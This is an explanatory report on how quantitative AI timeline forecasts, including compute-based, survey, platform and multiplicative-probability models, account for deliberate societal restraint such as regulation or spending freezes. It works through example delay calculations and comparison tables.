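# How quantitative AI timeline models represent deliberate societal restraint

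## What a timeline model is and what counts as restraint

A quantitative AI timeline model estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability or economic effect. Most models extrapolate trends in companies' spending on AI, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. The output is a date or, more often, a probability distribution over dates.

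Trends of this kind describe what developers can do, which may differ from what societies will let them do. A legislature could cap the size of AI projects, residents could block data centres, and rival governments could agree to stop at some level of capability. People who think societies could choose to slow AI often point to technologies that seem to have been deliberately slowed, such as civil nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe, human reproductive cloning and supersonic airliners. Whether a modeller can learn anything from these cases depends on what the model contains and on what exactly happened to each technology.

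### From inputs to a date

The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which the research group Epoch AI built in 2023, is the simplest way to see how a timeline model works. Its predicted dates are outdated, but many later models share its structure. It starts with the number of dollars a developer will spend, in each future year, on a single training run (the long computation in which an AI system learns from data). It multiplies that number by the arithmetic operations a dollar buys. The product is an amount of *compute*, the computing power used for training, testing or running AI. A developer that spends $1 billion at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar has 10²⁷ operations to train with.

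Algorithms come in as a multiplier. A better training method, or cleaner data, lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* accordingly defines *effective compute* as training compute times the gain in efficiency. If the developer's methods are ten times as efficient as those of some base year, its 10²⁷ operations count as 10²⁸. The last ingredient is a requirement: the effective compute at which the modeller supposes the AI in question becomes possible. Write *I* for the dollars invested in a given year, *F* for operations per dollar, *A* for the algorithmic multiplier and *T* for the requirement. The AI is within reach in the first year in which

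*A* × *I* × *F* > *T*.

If *T* is 10³⁰, the developer in the example is short by a factor of 100. Modellers measure such gaps in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so this one is two orders of magnitude.

Published estimates differ on how long it takes to gain an order of magnitude of effective compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a Forethought study of how fast AI might improve once AI does the research, puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, so an order of magnitude takes roughly one year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year for software alone, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Training compute for leading models has also grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field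 for the RAND Corporation. Combined with Epoch AI's best guess, that growth implies that effective compute rises about fiftyfold a year, or an order of magnitude every seven months. Combined with the low end of Epoch AI's range, it gives roughly Forethought's figure. A law that set developers back by one order of magnitude would therefore delay them by about a year on Forethought's estimate, but only about seven months on the estimate using Epoch AI's best guess.

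The multiplication is also valid only if an algorithmic gain is equally large at every scale of compute, which may well be false. Epoch AI discusses an experiment in which switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, improved efficiency 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains grow with scale like this, a cap on compute also reduces algorithmic progress.

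Epoch AI's 2023 model extrapolates the past trend in algorithmic progress. Other models derive algorithmic progress from research labour, from the compute that researchers have for experiments, or from both. Once AI systems do part of the research, this creates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. An *economic takeoff model* adds investment to this loop. Automation raises output, and some of that output is invested in more compute.

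### Milestones and distributions

To define the requirement *T*, the modeller has to specify which AI it is for. That target is the *milestone*, and its wording matters a good deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Automated Coder* is the point at which AI can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is the point at which AI equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. A policy could lengthen the time between two such milestones, called the *takeoff period*, without changing the date of the earlier one.

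The output is a distribution because nobody knows the inputs well. The same update contains a model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, that is simple enough to check by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the uplift in August 2026 at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and placed Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Changing only the doubling time, to 3.5 months, gives 15 months. Changing only the starting uplift, to 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, gives 44 months. The AI Futures Project published a newer update in November, so the spread between these results matters more here than the months themselves.

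Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty by running its calculation many times, each time drawing every input from a range of plausible values. The probability of the milestone by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. With the 2023 inputs, 10% of runs reached the milestone by 2025, 50% by 2029, and 90% only by 2084. The 90% date is so late partly because the model caps spending at a set share of world output and also caps algorithmic gains.

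Forecasters often adjust the model's result by hand. Brendan Halstead, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, thought his model's 70% probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. He did so for technical reasons and to account for unknown unknowns. A forecaster who expected regulation could make the same cut at the same step, and a reader who saw only the final number could not tell which reason was behind it.

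### Full speed, or what will actually happen

A *full-speed forecast* is conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project now issues such forecasts. An *unconditional forecast* estimates what will actually happen, including the chance of restraint. If a full-speed forecast gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030, and there is a 20% chance that governments delay it past that year, the unconditional figure is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Two forecasters who publish 50% and 40% may therefore agree on every technical question.

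The sum rests on an unstated assumption that restraint is as likely when AI advances quickly as when it advances slowly. If fast progress is what alarms governments, restraint will occur mostly in futures where the milestone would otherwise have come early. In the extreme case, the unconditional figure drops to 30%.

Restraint can also begin in any year, so its probability has to be stated for a given period. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, use the example of a severe depression that comes once in 200 years, which has a hazard of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over two decades. If restraint has a hazard of 5% a year, the chance that it begins before a milestone is 19% when the milestone is four years away and 40% when it is ten years away,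 so the same probability of restraint can't be used in both forecasts. There is also little reason to hold the rate constant, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the odds of regulation to rise steeply once machines can think and talk and their cost is falling.

### Restraint and other slowdowns

*Deliberate restraint* means slowing or forgoing a technology by choice, through law, public opposition, professional norms or agreement. Slowdowns caused by cost, physics, a shortage of electricity or a lack of customers are involuntary. Sarma and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that current trends persist, but note that a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulatory intervention could end those trends. Of these, only backlash and regulation are deliberate restraint.

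A deliberate slowdown and one that nobody chose can look identical in a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. No one in this scenario has chosen to hold AI back, so a full-speed forecast could include the whole four-year delay. If a treaty had produced the same compute curve, the model would have given the same date, but the delay would have counted as restraint.

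Some causes are hard to classify as either restraint or a practical limit. A data centre may lack electricity because the utility cannot get transformers or because neighbours blocked the power line, and a graph of installed chips will not show which.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt, similarly separates deliberate decisions from delays that nobody quite decided on. For centuries, for example, no one in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The deliberate cases include the treaties that ended Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. Maas reserves the word "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, whereas this report also counts a decision to delay one for ten years.

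### Development and deployment

Maas's definition covers withholding the development of a technology "or at least" its deployment. These are different events for a modeller, because a country may forbid AI in courts and hospitals while its laboratories continue developing it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products and workflows incorporate it, and society measurably changes. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

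In a *compute-based model*, one driven by growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency, the ban on AI in courts and hospitals does not change the forecast date if spending follows a fixed trend. In an economic takeoff model it does, because lost sales reduce output and investment in the next round of chips. Models that use sales to estimate capability can also give a misleading date. One method in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* fits the leading developer's revenue to the capability of its systems and extrapolates to the revenue expected at Automated Coder. A ban on selling AI would lower revenue at every level of capability. Unless the forecaster also lowered the revenue target, the method would give a later date even if nothing in the laboratories had changed.

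Restricting deployment is hard to distinguish from restricting development when the company using AI is also developing it. A rule against using AI inside AI companies is formally a restriction on deployment, but if AI does much of the research there, the rule slows development.

### Four ways restraint can enter a model

Suppose a hypothetical milestone requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than is available at the start of 2027. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the milestone arrives at the start of 2031.

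The modeller can assume that there is no restraint. The answer then stays at 2031, which is fine as long as the modeller labels it "full speed".

A modeller can also give restraint a single probability. If regulation has a 25% chance of derailing the project, the milestone has a 75% chance of arriving in 2031. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this method. They estimate a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation, separate from their estimates for war, pandemic and depression, and multiply it by the probabilities of the other steps. The method leaves out the length of the delay, so the milestone has no date in the 25% of cases where regulation derails the project.

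Restraint can also enter as a change to an input. Suppose a law takes effect at the start of 2029 and halves the growth of effective compute. The remaining two orders of magnitude now take four years, which moves the milestone from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project rebuilt part of its model in 2026 to simulate policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. This approach yields a delay in years, but the modeler has to specify when the law starts, how severe it is and when it ends, and the calculation doesn't estimate whether any legislature would pass it. Assigning the law a probability partly addresses this. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, the model gives a 75% chance of 2031 and a 25% chance of 2033.

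The most ambitious option is to make restraint a choice by actors inside the model. For example, two rival governments might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but fear being the only one to do so. The modeller specifies how they weigh danger against falling behind, and the model calculates whether they restrain themselves, so the date, 2031 or 2033, becomes a result. That result depends heavily on the *catch-up time*, which is how long a trailing country needs to reach the capability of a leader that has stopped. The weakness of this approach is that assumptions about what governments want are harder to check than assumptions about chips.

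### Five measures of restraint

A modeller needs numbers to represent a law's timing and severity, and earlier technologies are an obvious source. A description such as "public opposition killed it" doesn't provide any. Five measures make a case more usable, and an invented home-heating fuel can illustrate them. The fuel goes on sale in 2000. After an explosion in 2005, countries with 40% of the world's heating demand ban new installations until 2017. During the ban, installations in those countries are 90% below the level expected from the earlier trend.

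| Measure | What it records | The heating fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | When restraint began | 2005, five years after the first sales |
| Depth | How far activity fell below its expected path where restraint applied | 90% |
| Breadth | How much of the world restraint covered | 40% of heating demand |
| Duration | How long it lasted | 12 years |
| Attributable share | How much of the shortfall restraint caused | Two thirds |

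The attributable share is hard to estimate and requires a fact that isn't in the table. The price of the fuel rose in 2006, and installations fell 30% below trend in countries without a ban. If the price rise had the same effect everywhere, it accounts for 30 of the 90 points and the ban for the other 60, or two thirds. That share would be too low if the bans shrank the market and so raised the price themselves. It would be too high if suppliers shifted their stock to the countries that still allowed the fuel and kept sales up there.

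In real cases, it is seldom possible to separate deliberate restraint from other causes. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost, with no way to separate their effects. He reports that electric cars lost the American market after the 1900s because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, though the batteries of the time are an obvious alternative explanation. He also argues that historians undercount restraint, because unbuilt machines leave few traces and a refusal to build one looks in hindsight like a judgement that it would never have worked. He may be right, but someone looking for restraint will be tempted to count commercial failures too, and a modeller who takes numbers from such a list will overstate what opposition can do.

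The heating fuel ban removed 60% of expected installations in 40% of the market, or 24% of the world total, for twelve years. A modeller who entered the 90% as a worldwide cut would have overstated the restraint almost fourfold.

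## Forecasts that assume no restraint or give it a single probability

Before adding restraint to a forecast, a modeller has to know how much the forecast already includes. Published dates often leave this unclear, and in one prominent case the forecasters themselves had not agreed on it.

### The AI Futures Project's condition

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made clear whether its dates were predictions of what would happen or assumed that nothing, including government intervention, would hold AI back. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasters adjusted for non-technical slowdowns. In practice they had given the matter little thought, and some were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. They have now settled on full-speed forecasts, which they consider more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown,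 and have edited the supplement to match.

The change makes older and newer dates hard to compare. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They credited faster growth in time horizons and strong new models, and there is no reason to doubt them. But a forecaster who stopped allowing for regulation in August would have moved to an earlier date even without any technical news. The clarification doesn't identify what each forecaster had assumed, so outsiders can't correct for this.

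Readers of the AI Futures Project's August post quoted Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI as November 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved the group's dates earlier again in November. All of them now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

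The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a looser condition than August's "as fast as is technically feasible". A mandatory safety review that delayed developers by a month would violate the August condition but presumably not the November one.

Neither condition removes the effects of past restraint from the data. As a check on his forecast, Kokotajlo compares real events with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the project published in 2025. He thinks the world is moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would bring Automated Coder in mid-2027. If objections to data centres or limits on chip exports account for some of the missing 25%, his estimate assumes they will keep slowing progress. A full-speed forecast that extrapolates a trend therefore in effect assumes that restraint will stay at its recent level.

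### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their best-known question was about *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

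It is unclear whether regulation counts as such a disruption. A world war plainly would, but a treaty that capped the size of AI training runs would leave most of human science untouched, and a respondent who favoured the treaty might not call it negative. Some respondents presumably assumed there would be no regulation and others allowed for it, in which case the published date combines forecasts made under different assumptions.

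The instruction about feasibility also excludes only some restraint. For 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if a leading laboratory "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". This definition excludes the laboratory's own choice in the final year but not earlier restraint, because what a laboratory can build in 2035 depends on the research that governments allowed until then.

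Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a very similar question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, but left out the assumption about disruption. These respondents gave a 50% date of 2116. Expected wars, bans and other disruption may explain some of the 69-year gap, but Grace and colleagues also suggest other possible causes. Respondents had just thought through specific occupations, may have pictured more physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Answers also shift a great deal when the question changes in ways unrelated to politics. Respondents who named a year for each probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

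Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025 that she had run a fourth wave in 2024 but that its results were still to come. She added that the questions are almost identical each time. The wording of the 2023 survey is now more useful than the dates its respondents forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, did worse.

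### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, scores forecasts against what happens. If a treaty delays a milestone by six years, the correct answer is six years later, and forecasters who ignored that possibility lose points. They therefore have a reason to allow for restraint, but the site's median doesn't show how much they allowed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post, who forecasts professionally for Metaculus, described loosely tracking the chance of an AI pause and letting some of that intuition into forecasts of labour automation.

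On 4 September 2026, another commenter recorded a Metaculus median of February 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), more than four years after Kokotajlo's date of November 2028. Some of the gap may be an allowance for restraint, but the whole gap can't be read as an estimate of it, because the two milestones are defined differently and Kokotajlo expects faster technical progress than most people do.

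Expert panels have the same problem when their questions concern real events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The public may have given a later date because it doubts the technology or because it expects politicians to interfere with it, and the medians don't show which.

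### Restraint as one factor in a product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give restraint its own probability. They estimate the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour and companies have deployed it at scale. They list ten events that must all happen, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

| Event by 2043 | Probability |
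|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Developers find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail the project | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% |
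| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation takes into account fear over jobs, unrest and alarm among security officials. The 90% chance of avoiding delay caused by AI also covers some deliberate restraint. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine an expensive superintelligent system that warns people to slow down, and following that advice would be a choice to show restraint. Together, the two factors imply up to a 37% chance that restraint derails the project.

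If only the regulation factor changes, the result changes in proportion. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with each of the top five factors, which cover technology and industry, raised to 90%.

| Chance of avoiding derailment by regulation | Original factors | Top five factors at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.57% | 32% |
| 70% | 0.40% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.29% | 16% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 3% |

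With the original factors, a guarantee against regulation would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to the forecast, because the top five factors multiply to about 1%. With the higher factors, the same guarantee would add almost ten points. Progress since 2023 makes the original technical estimates look too low, and the more a forecaster raises them, the more the forecast depends on the guess about regulation.

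### Regulation as a reason for long timelines

Some people have argued that forecasts should make a much larger allowance for politics. In 2021, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, gave three reasons to expect long timelines: regulation could slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power, new technologies usually take decades to spread, and people tend to overestimate how general current AI is. He thought forecasters were leaving out all three, and that including them would add a few decades to their dates. He found it hard to see transformative AI arriving within 50 years.

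Critics objected that the same reasoning would apply to almost any technology, and that it gave no reason to expect 50 years rather than five. They also pointed out that regulators can restrict what a company sells much more easily than what its researchers try in an office. Barnett replied that he was adding evidence that existing forecasts lacked, not attempting a complete estimate. That is a fair defence, but a modeller can learn from his argument only which way to correct a forecast, not by how much. The argument has some force against compute-based models in particular. If computing power is the bottleneck, as it is in those models, governments can find and control it, because chip factories are enormous and cost billions of dollars.

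In an essay for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, Trevor Klee argued that public backlash and regulation should by themselves cut the fund's estimated probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%. He noted that the fund had based its 20% only on technical considerations. Klee expected an AI of intermediate ability to cause a widely publicised accident, after which regulation would delay AGI by at least a few decades, much as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island set back nuclear power in the United States. He answered the objection that China would take the lead by arguing that its government would suppress AI once officials saw it as a threat to their control.

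Klee's cut from 20% to 2% amounts to a factor of 10%, compared with 70% in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. His mechanism deserves more attention than his 2%, because he wrote that he didn't understand how anyone could assign an exact probability to AGI by 2043, and the contest offered $1.5 million for an argument that moved the fund's estimate below 3%.

### What a single factor leaves out

Both the 70% and the 10% depend on the deadline as well as on political will. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a law that delays the milestone by eight years. If the milestone would otherwise arrive in 2037, the law pushes it to 2045, past the 2043 deadline, and the chance of avoiding derailment is 60%. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the law pushes it only to 2038, and the chance is 100%, though the politics are the same. A forecaster who has moved the technical date earlier since 2023 and kept the 70%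 is therefore predicting longer or more likely delays, probably without meaning to.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this problem for economic depressions by multiplying a 10% chance of a severe depression by a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past 2043, which gives 5%. For regulation, their table gives only the final probability, 30%. Splitting it in the same way would require a forecaster to specify when a law would take effect, how restrictive it would be and how long it would last.

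The 30% figure also covers restrictions on use, because the milestone requires deployment at scale. Such restrictions would delay Automated Coder much less, because a company can reach it on its own premises, so a modeller shouldn't copy the 30% into an Automated Coder forecast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the complaint that multiplying ten numbers is bound to produce a small one. They are right that the product is exact, even when the events are correlated, as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it. But people find such conditional estimates hard to make. Suppose a forecaster mistakenly enters the overall chances of avoiding derailment by regulation and by war, 70% each, as though the two were independent. The calculation then gives a 49% chance of avoiding both. If the same tensions would cause both, so that the bad cases overlap completely, the true figure is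 70% and the final answer rises from 0.40% to 0.57%. If fear of a rival keeps governments from regulating, war is more likely in the futures without regulation. In the extreme case, where regulation and war never derail the same future, the chance of avoiding both falls to 40% and the final answer to 0.33%.

A forecaster can also count restraint twice. For example, someone who expects residents to block power stations might lower the 46% for chips and power, then deduct for the same opposition again under regulation.

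### The case for leaving restraint out

These difficulties are one argument for publishing a full-speed date and letting readers adjust it themselves. Another is that a legislator deciding whether to slow AI needs to know what will happen if she doesn't. If the forecast includes a 30% chance that legislators will act, it is partly a prediction of her own vote, and she may conclude from the later date that there is no hurry. Leaving politics out also keeps forecasters to subjects they know. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's course.

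The argument is weaker for readers with no say in policy. A student choosing a career or a pension fund choosing investments has to plan for what will happen, and for that purpose a full-speed date is too early by an unknown amount. If regulation delays AI by 20 years, every full-speed forecast will be technically correct because it assumed no restraint, but it will have omitted the factor that mattered most.

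Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027 and Congress has passed a modest law, Lifland and colleagues could argue indefinitely with their critics about whether the slowdown was "substantial". Many readers will miss the condition because it is in brackets beneath the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

One commenter on the August post wanted another group to publish regular forecasts of AI policy alongside the technical ones. Legislators could then use the date that assumes no restraint, and everyone else could use the policy forecasts to adjust it.

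## Compute-based models: from a limit on computing power to a delay

A policy forecast might give a law a 30% chance of passing, but to adjust a date with that figure, a modeller also needs to know how many months of delay the law would cause. A compute-based model can estimate the delay for laws that limit computing power, because compute is already one of its inputs. However, the same freeze on spending delays a milestone by two years under one set of assumptions and by almost nine under another. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether the modeller expects algorithms to keep improving once compute stops growing.

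### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at a large philanthropic foundation, published a draft report that shaped most later work of this kind. She wanted to forecast *transformative AI*, AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her method treats compute as a key bottleneck. This replaces the vague question of when machines will be good enough with the question of how many operations are needed.

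Nobody knew that number, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Her "anchors" include the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and, at the high end, the computation evolution performed to produce brains. She combined them into a very wide probability distribution over the number of operations needed with 2020 algorithms. The requirement rises by about five orders of magnitude if an AI has to work for a month, rather than ten seconds, on each example it learns from.

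The other half of the method estimates when a developer could obtain that much compute, based on hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every two and a half years and that algorithms would improve at roughly that pace. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would climb to about $200 billion and then grow by only 3% a year. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with tournament forecasters' estimates, her best-guess model gave a 46% chance that the compute would be attainable by 2050, and her overall median was also 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

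None of the three inputs is political. The model estimates the year in which someone could afford the training run, so a government ban on an affordable run would not change the estimate. To represent such a law, a modeller would lower willingness to spend. Suppose the law caps spending on the largest run at $2 billion, a hundredth of Cotra's plateau. If compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years, as in the older model, developers need about eight years to make up the difference. If compute per dollar instead grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is closer to recent estimates, they need a little over three. The delay is longer in the older model only because it assumes slower progress in hardware and algorithms.

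### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy keeps Cotra's approach to estimating the compute requirement but models the path to it differently. His best guess is that training AI to do essentially all cognitive tasks takes 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI that can readily do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, takes 10³². The largest training run available for comparison used about 3 × 10²⁴. Davidson calls the distance between the two requirements the *effective FLOP gap* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and he thinks it could be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude.

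He then asks how fast developers would cross a gap of four. In a simple version with no help from AI, the crossing takes about eight years. The largest run uses a growing share of the world's AI chips, and growth slows once that share has little room left to rise. A fuller simulation that adds bottlenecks gives twelve years. The model then lets AI do part of the work. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Algorithms and chips then improve sooner, and a richer economy buys more chips. This feedback cuts the crossing from twelve years to five, and the median over 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is three years.

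The simulations give a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, ten years earlier than the biological anchors method gives from the same requirements. When Davidson ran them with a lower requirement, centred on about 10³¹ operations, the median fell to late 2033. He considered his assumption about algorithms conservative, and estimated that a more aggressive one would bring the date forward by two to five years. Simply adding the two changes gives a date between late 2028 and late 2031.

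Progress since 2023 supports a more aggressive assumption, though how aggressive is unclear. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 counts as 7 × 10²⁸ operations in Davidson's units if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, and as 10³² if they have improved tenfold a year. At 10³² operations, AI in his model can already do 20% of cognitive tasks.

Davidson states that his personal estimates allow for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an "unusually large effort to slow down" out of caution about catastrophe, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. He also expects superintelligence less than a year after human-level AI, unless people purposely slow down.

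Davidson's model includes regulation only as a reason companies might take time to adopt AI. Davidson expects little of this delay in AI research or chip production, because neither deals with the public, so both face fewer rules and less customer backlash. That may be true of consumer protection law, but legislators in California and New York have since written rules for AI developers themselves.

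The model does contain a moment when the world "wakes up" to what AI can do, which Davidson sets at the point where AI can automate 6% of tasks. From then on, money pours in. Spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year where it had grown by about 4%. There is no provision for a public that wakes up and is frightened. Davidson admits that his investment assumptions are "hacky" and that the model leaves out the actors' incentives. (GATE, a later economic takeoff model, makes investment a choice.)

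A modeller could still represent a law by changing one of several parameters. A cap on the size of training runs would lower the maximum share of the world's chips that one run can use. A moratorium on data centres would slow the growth of global spending on chips. Davidson lets AI systems doing software research use up to about 20% of the world's compute, and a rule on how companies divide their compute would lower that figure.

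A compulsory waiting period is harder to add. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer complained that the model doesn't represent delays between developing a system and using it, and pointed out that growth can accelerate without limit only if this delay shrinks towards zero. Suppose a regulator requires a three-month review before any new system may help with AI research. The cycle of better AI leading to better research can then repeat at most four times a year, however capable the systems become. The rule may have little effect early on, when each cycle takes a year anyway, but near the end of the takeoff it could determine the speed of the whole process.

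### Freezing spending

One can estimate the delay from a limit without running a simulation. Suppose spending on AI grows threefold a year, compute per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 1.4 × 3, or 12.6-fold a year, and a milestone that needs 1,000 times more of it is 2.7 years away. If a law freezes spending at today's level, growth falls to 1.4 × 3, or 4.2-fold a year, and the same milestone takes 4.8 years, a delay of 2.1 years.

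The assumed growth in spending is realistic, perhaps even low. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates fourfold annual growth at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With fourfold growth and no freeze, the milestone in the example would have arrived in under two and a half years, so the same freeze causes a slightly longer delay.

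A one-off cut delays developers much less than a freeze. If a law halved spending once and then let it grow threefold a year as before, developers would lose about seven and a half months. A modeller therefore needs to know whether a law limits the level of compute or its growth, which news reports about a proposed "cut" seldom make clear.

The analysis so far assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of how much compute is available. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips.

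### When algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into their model of the time horizon. Write *Y* for the time horizon, *C* for training compute, *E* for the compute that researchers use in experiments and *A* for the algorithmic multiplier. Their first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

The second concerns algorithms. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to

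*E*^λ / *A*^β,

where λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, and the better the algorithms already are, the harder it is to improve them.

For *A* to grow at a steady rate, this fraction has to stay constant, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of *E*, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of *A*. In the long run, then, algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so that the rates of two multiplied quantities add up.)

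Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of *Y* is γ times the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow at one rate, *g*, and

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model is possible only if γ was constant too. The time horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of *g*, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

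Before the spending freeze, compute grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, which requires a λ/β of 0.77. After the freeze, compute grows only through cheaper hardware, at 1.4-fold a year, and algorithmic improvement eventually slows to 1.3-fold a year. How soon it slows to that rate depends on λ itself. A shortage of experiments slows progress immediately if λ is high, but can take years to do so if λ is low.

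| Algorithms after spending freezes | Years to 1,000 times more effective compute | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2.7 | – |
| Keep improving threefold a year | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Slow down gradually (λ = 0.2) | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Slow down faster (λ = 0.77) | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Slow down at once | 11.6 | 8.9 |

Whitfill and colleagues use the assumption in the bottom row. They argue that the adjustment takes only months while compute is growing as fast as it has been, and slightly longer in a slowdown. The assumption is a fair approximation for a gentle slowdown, but it could overstate the delay by years for a sudden freeze.

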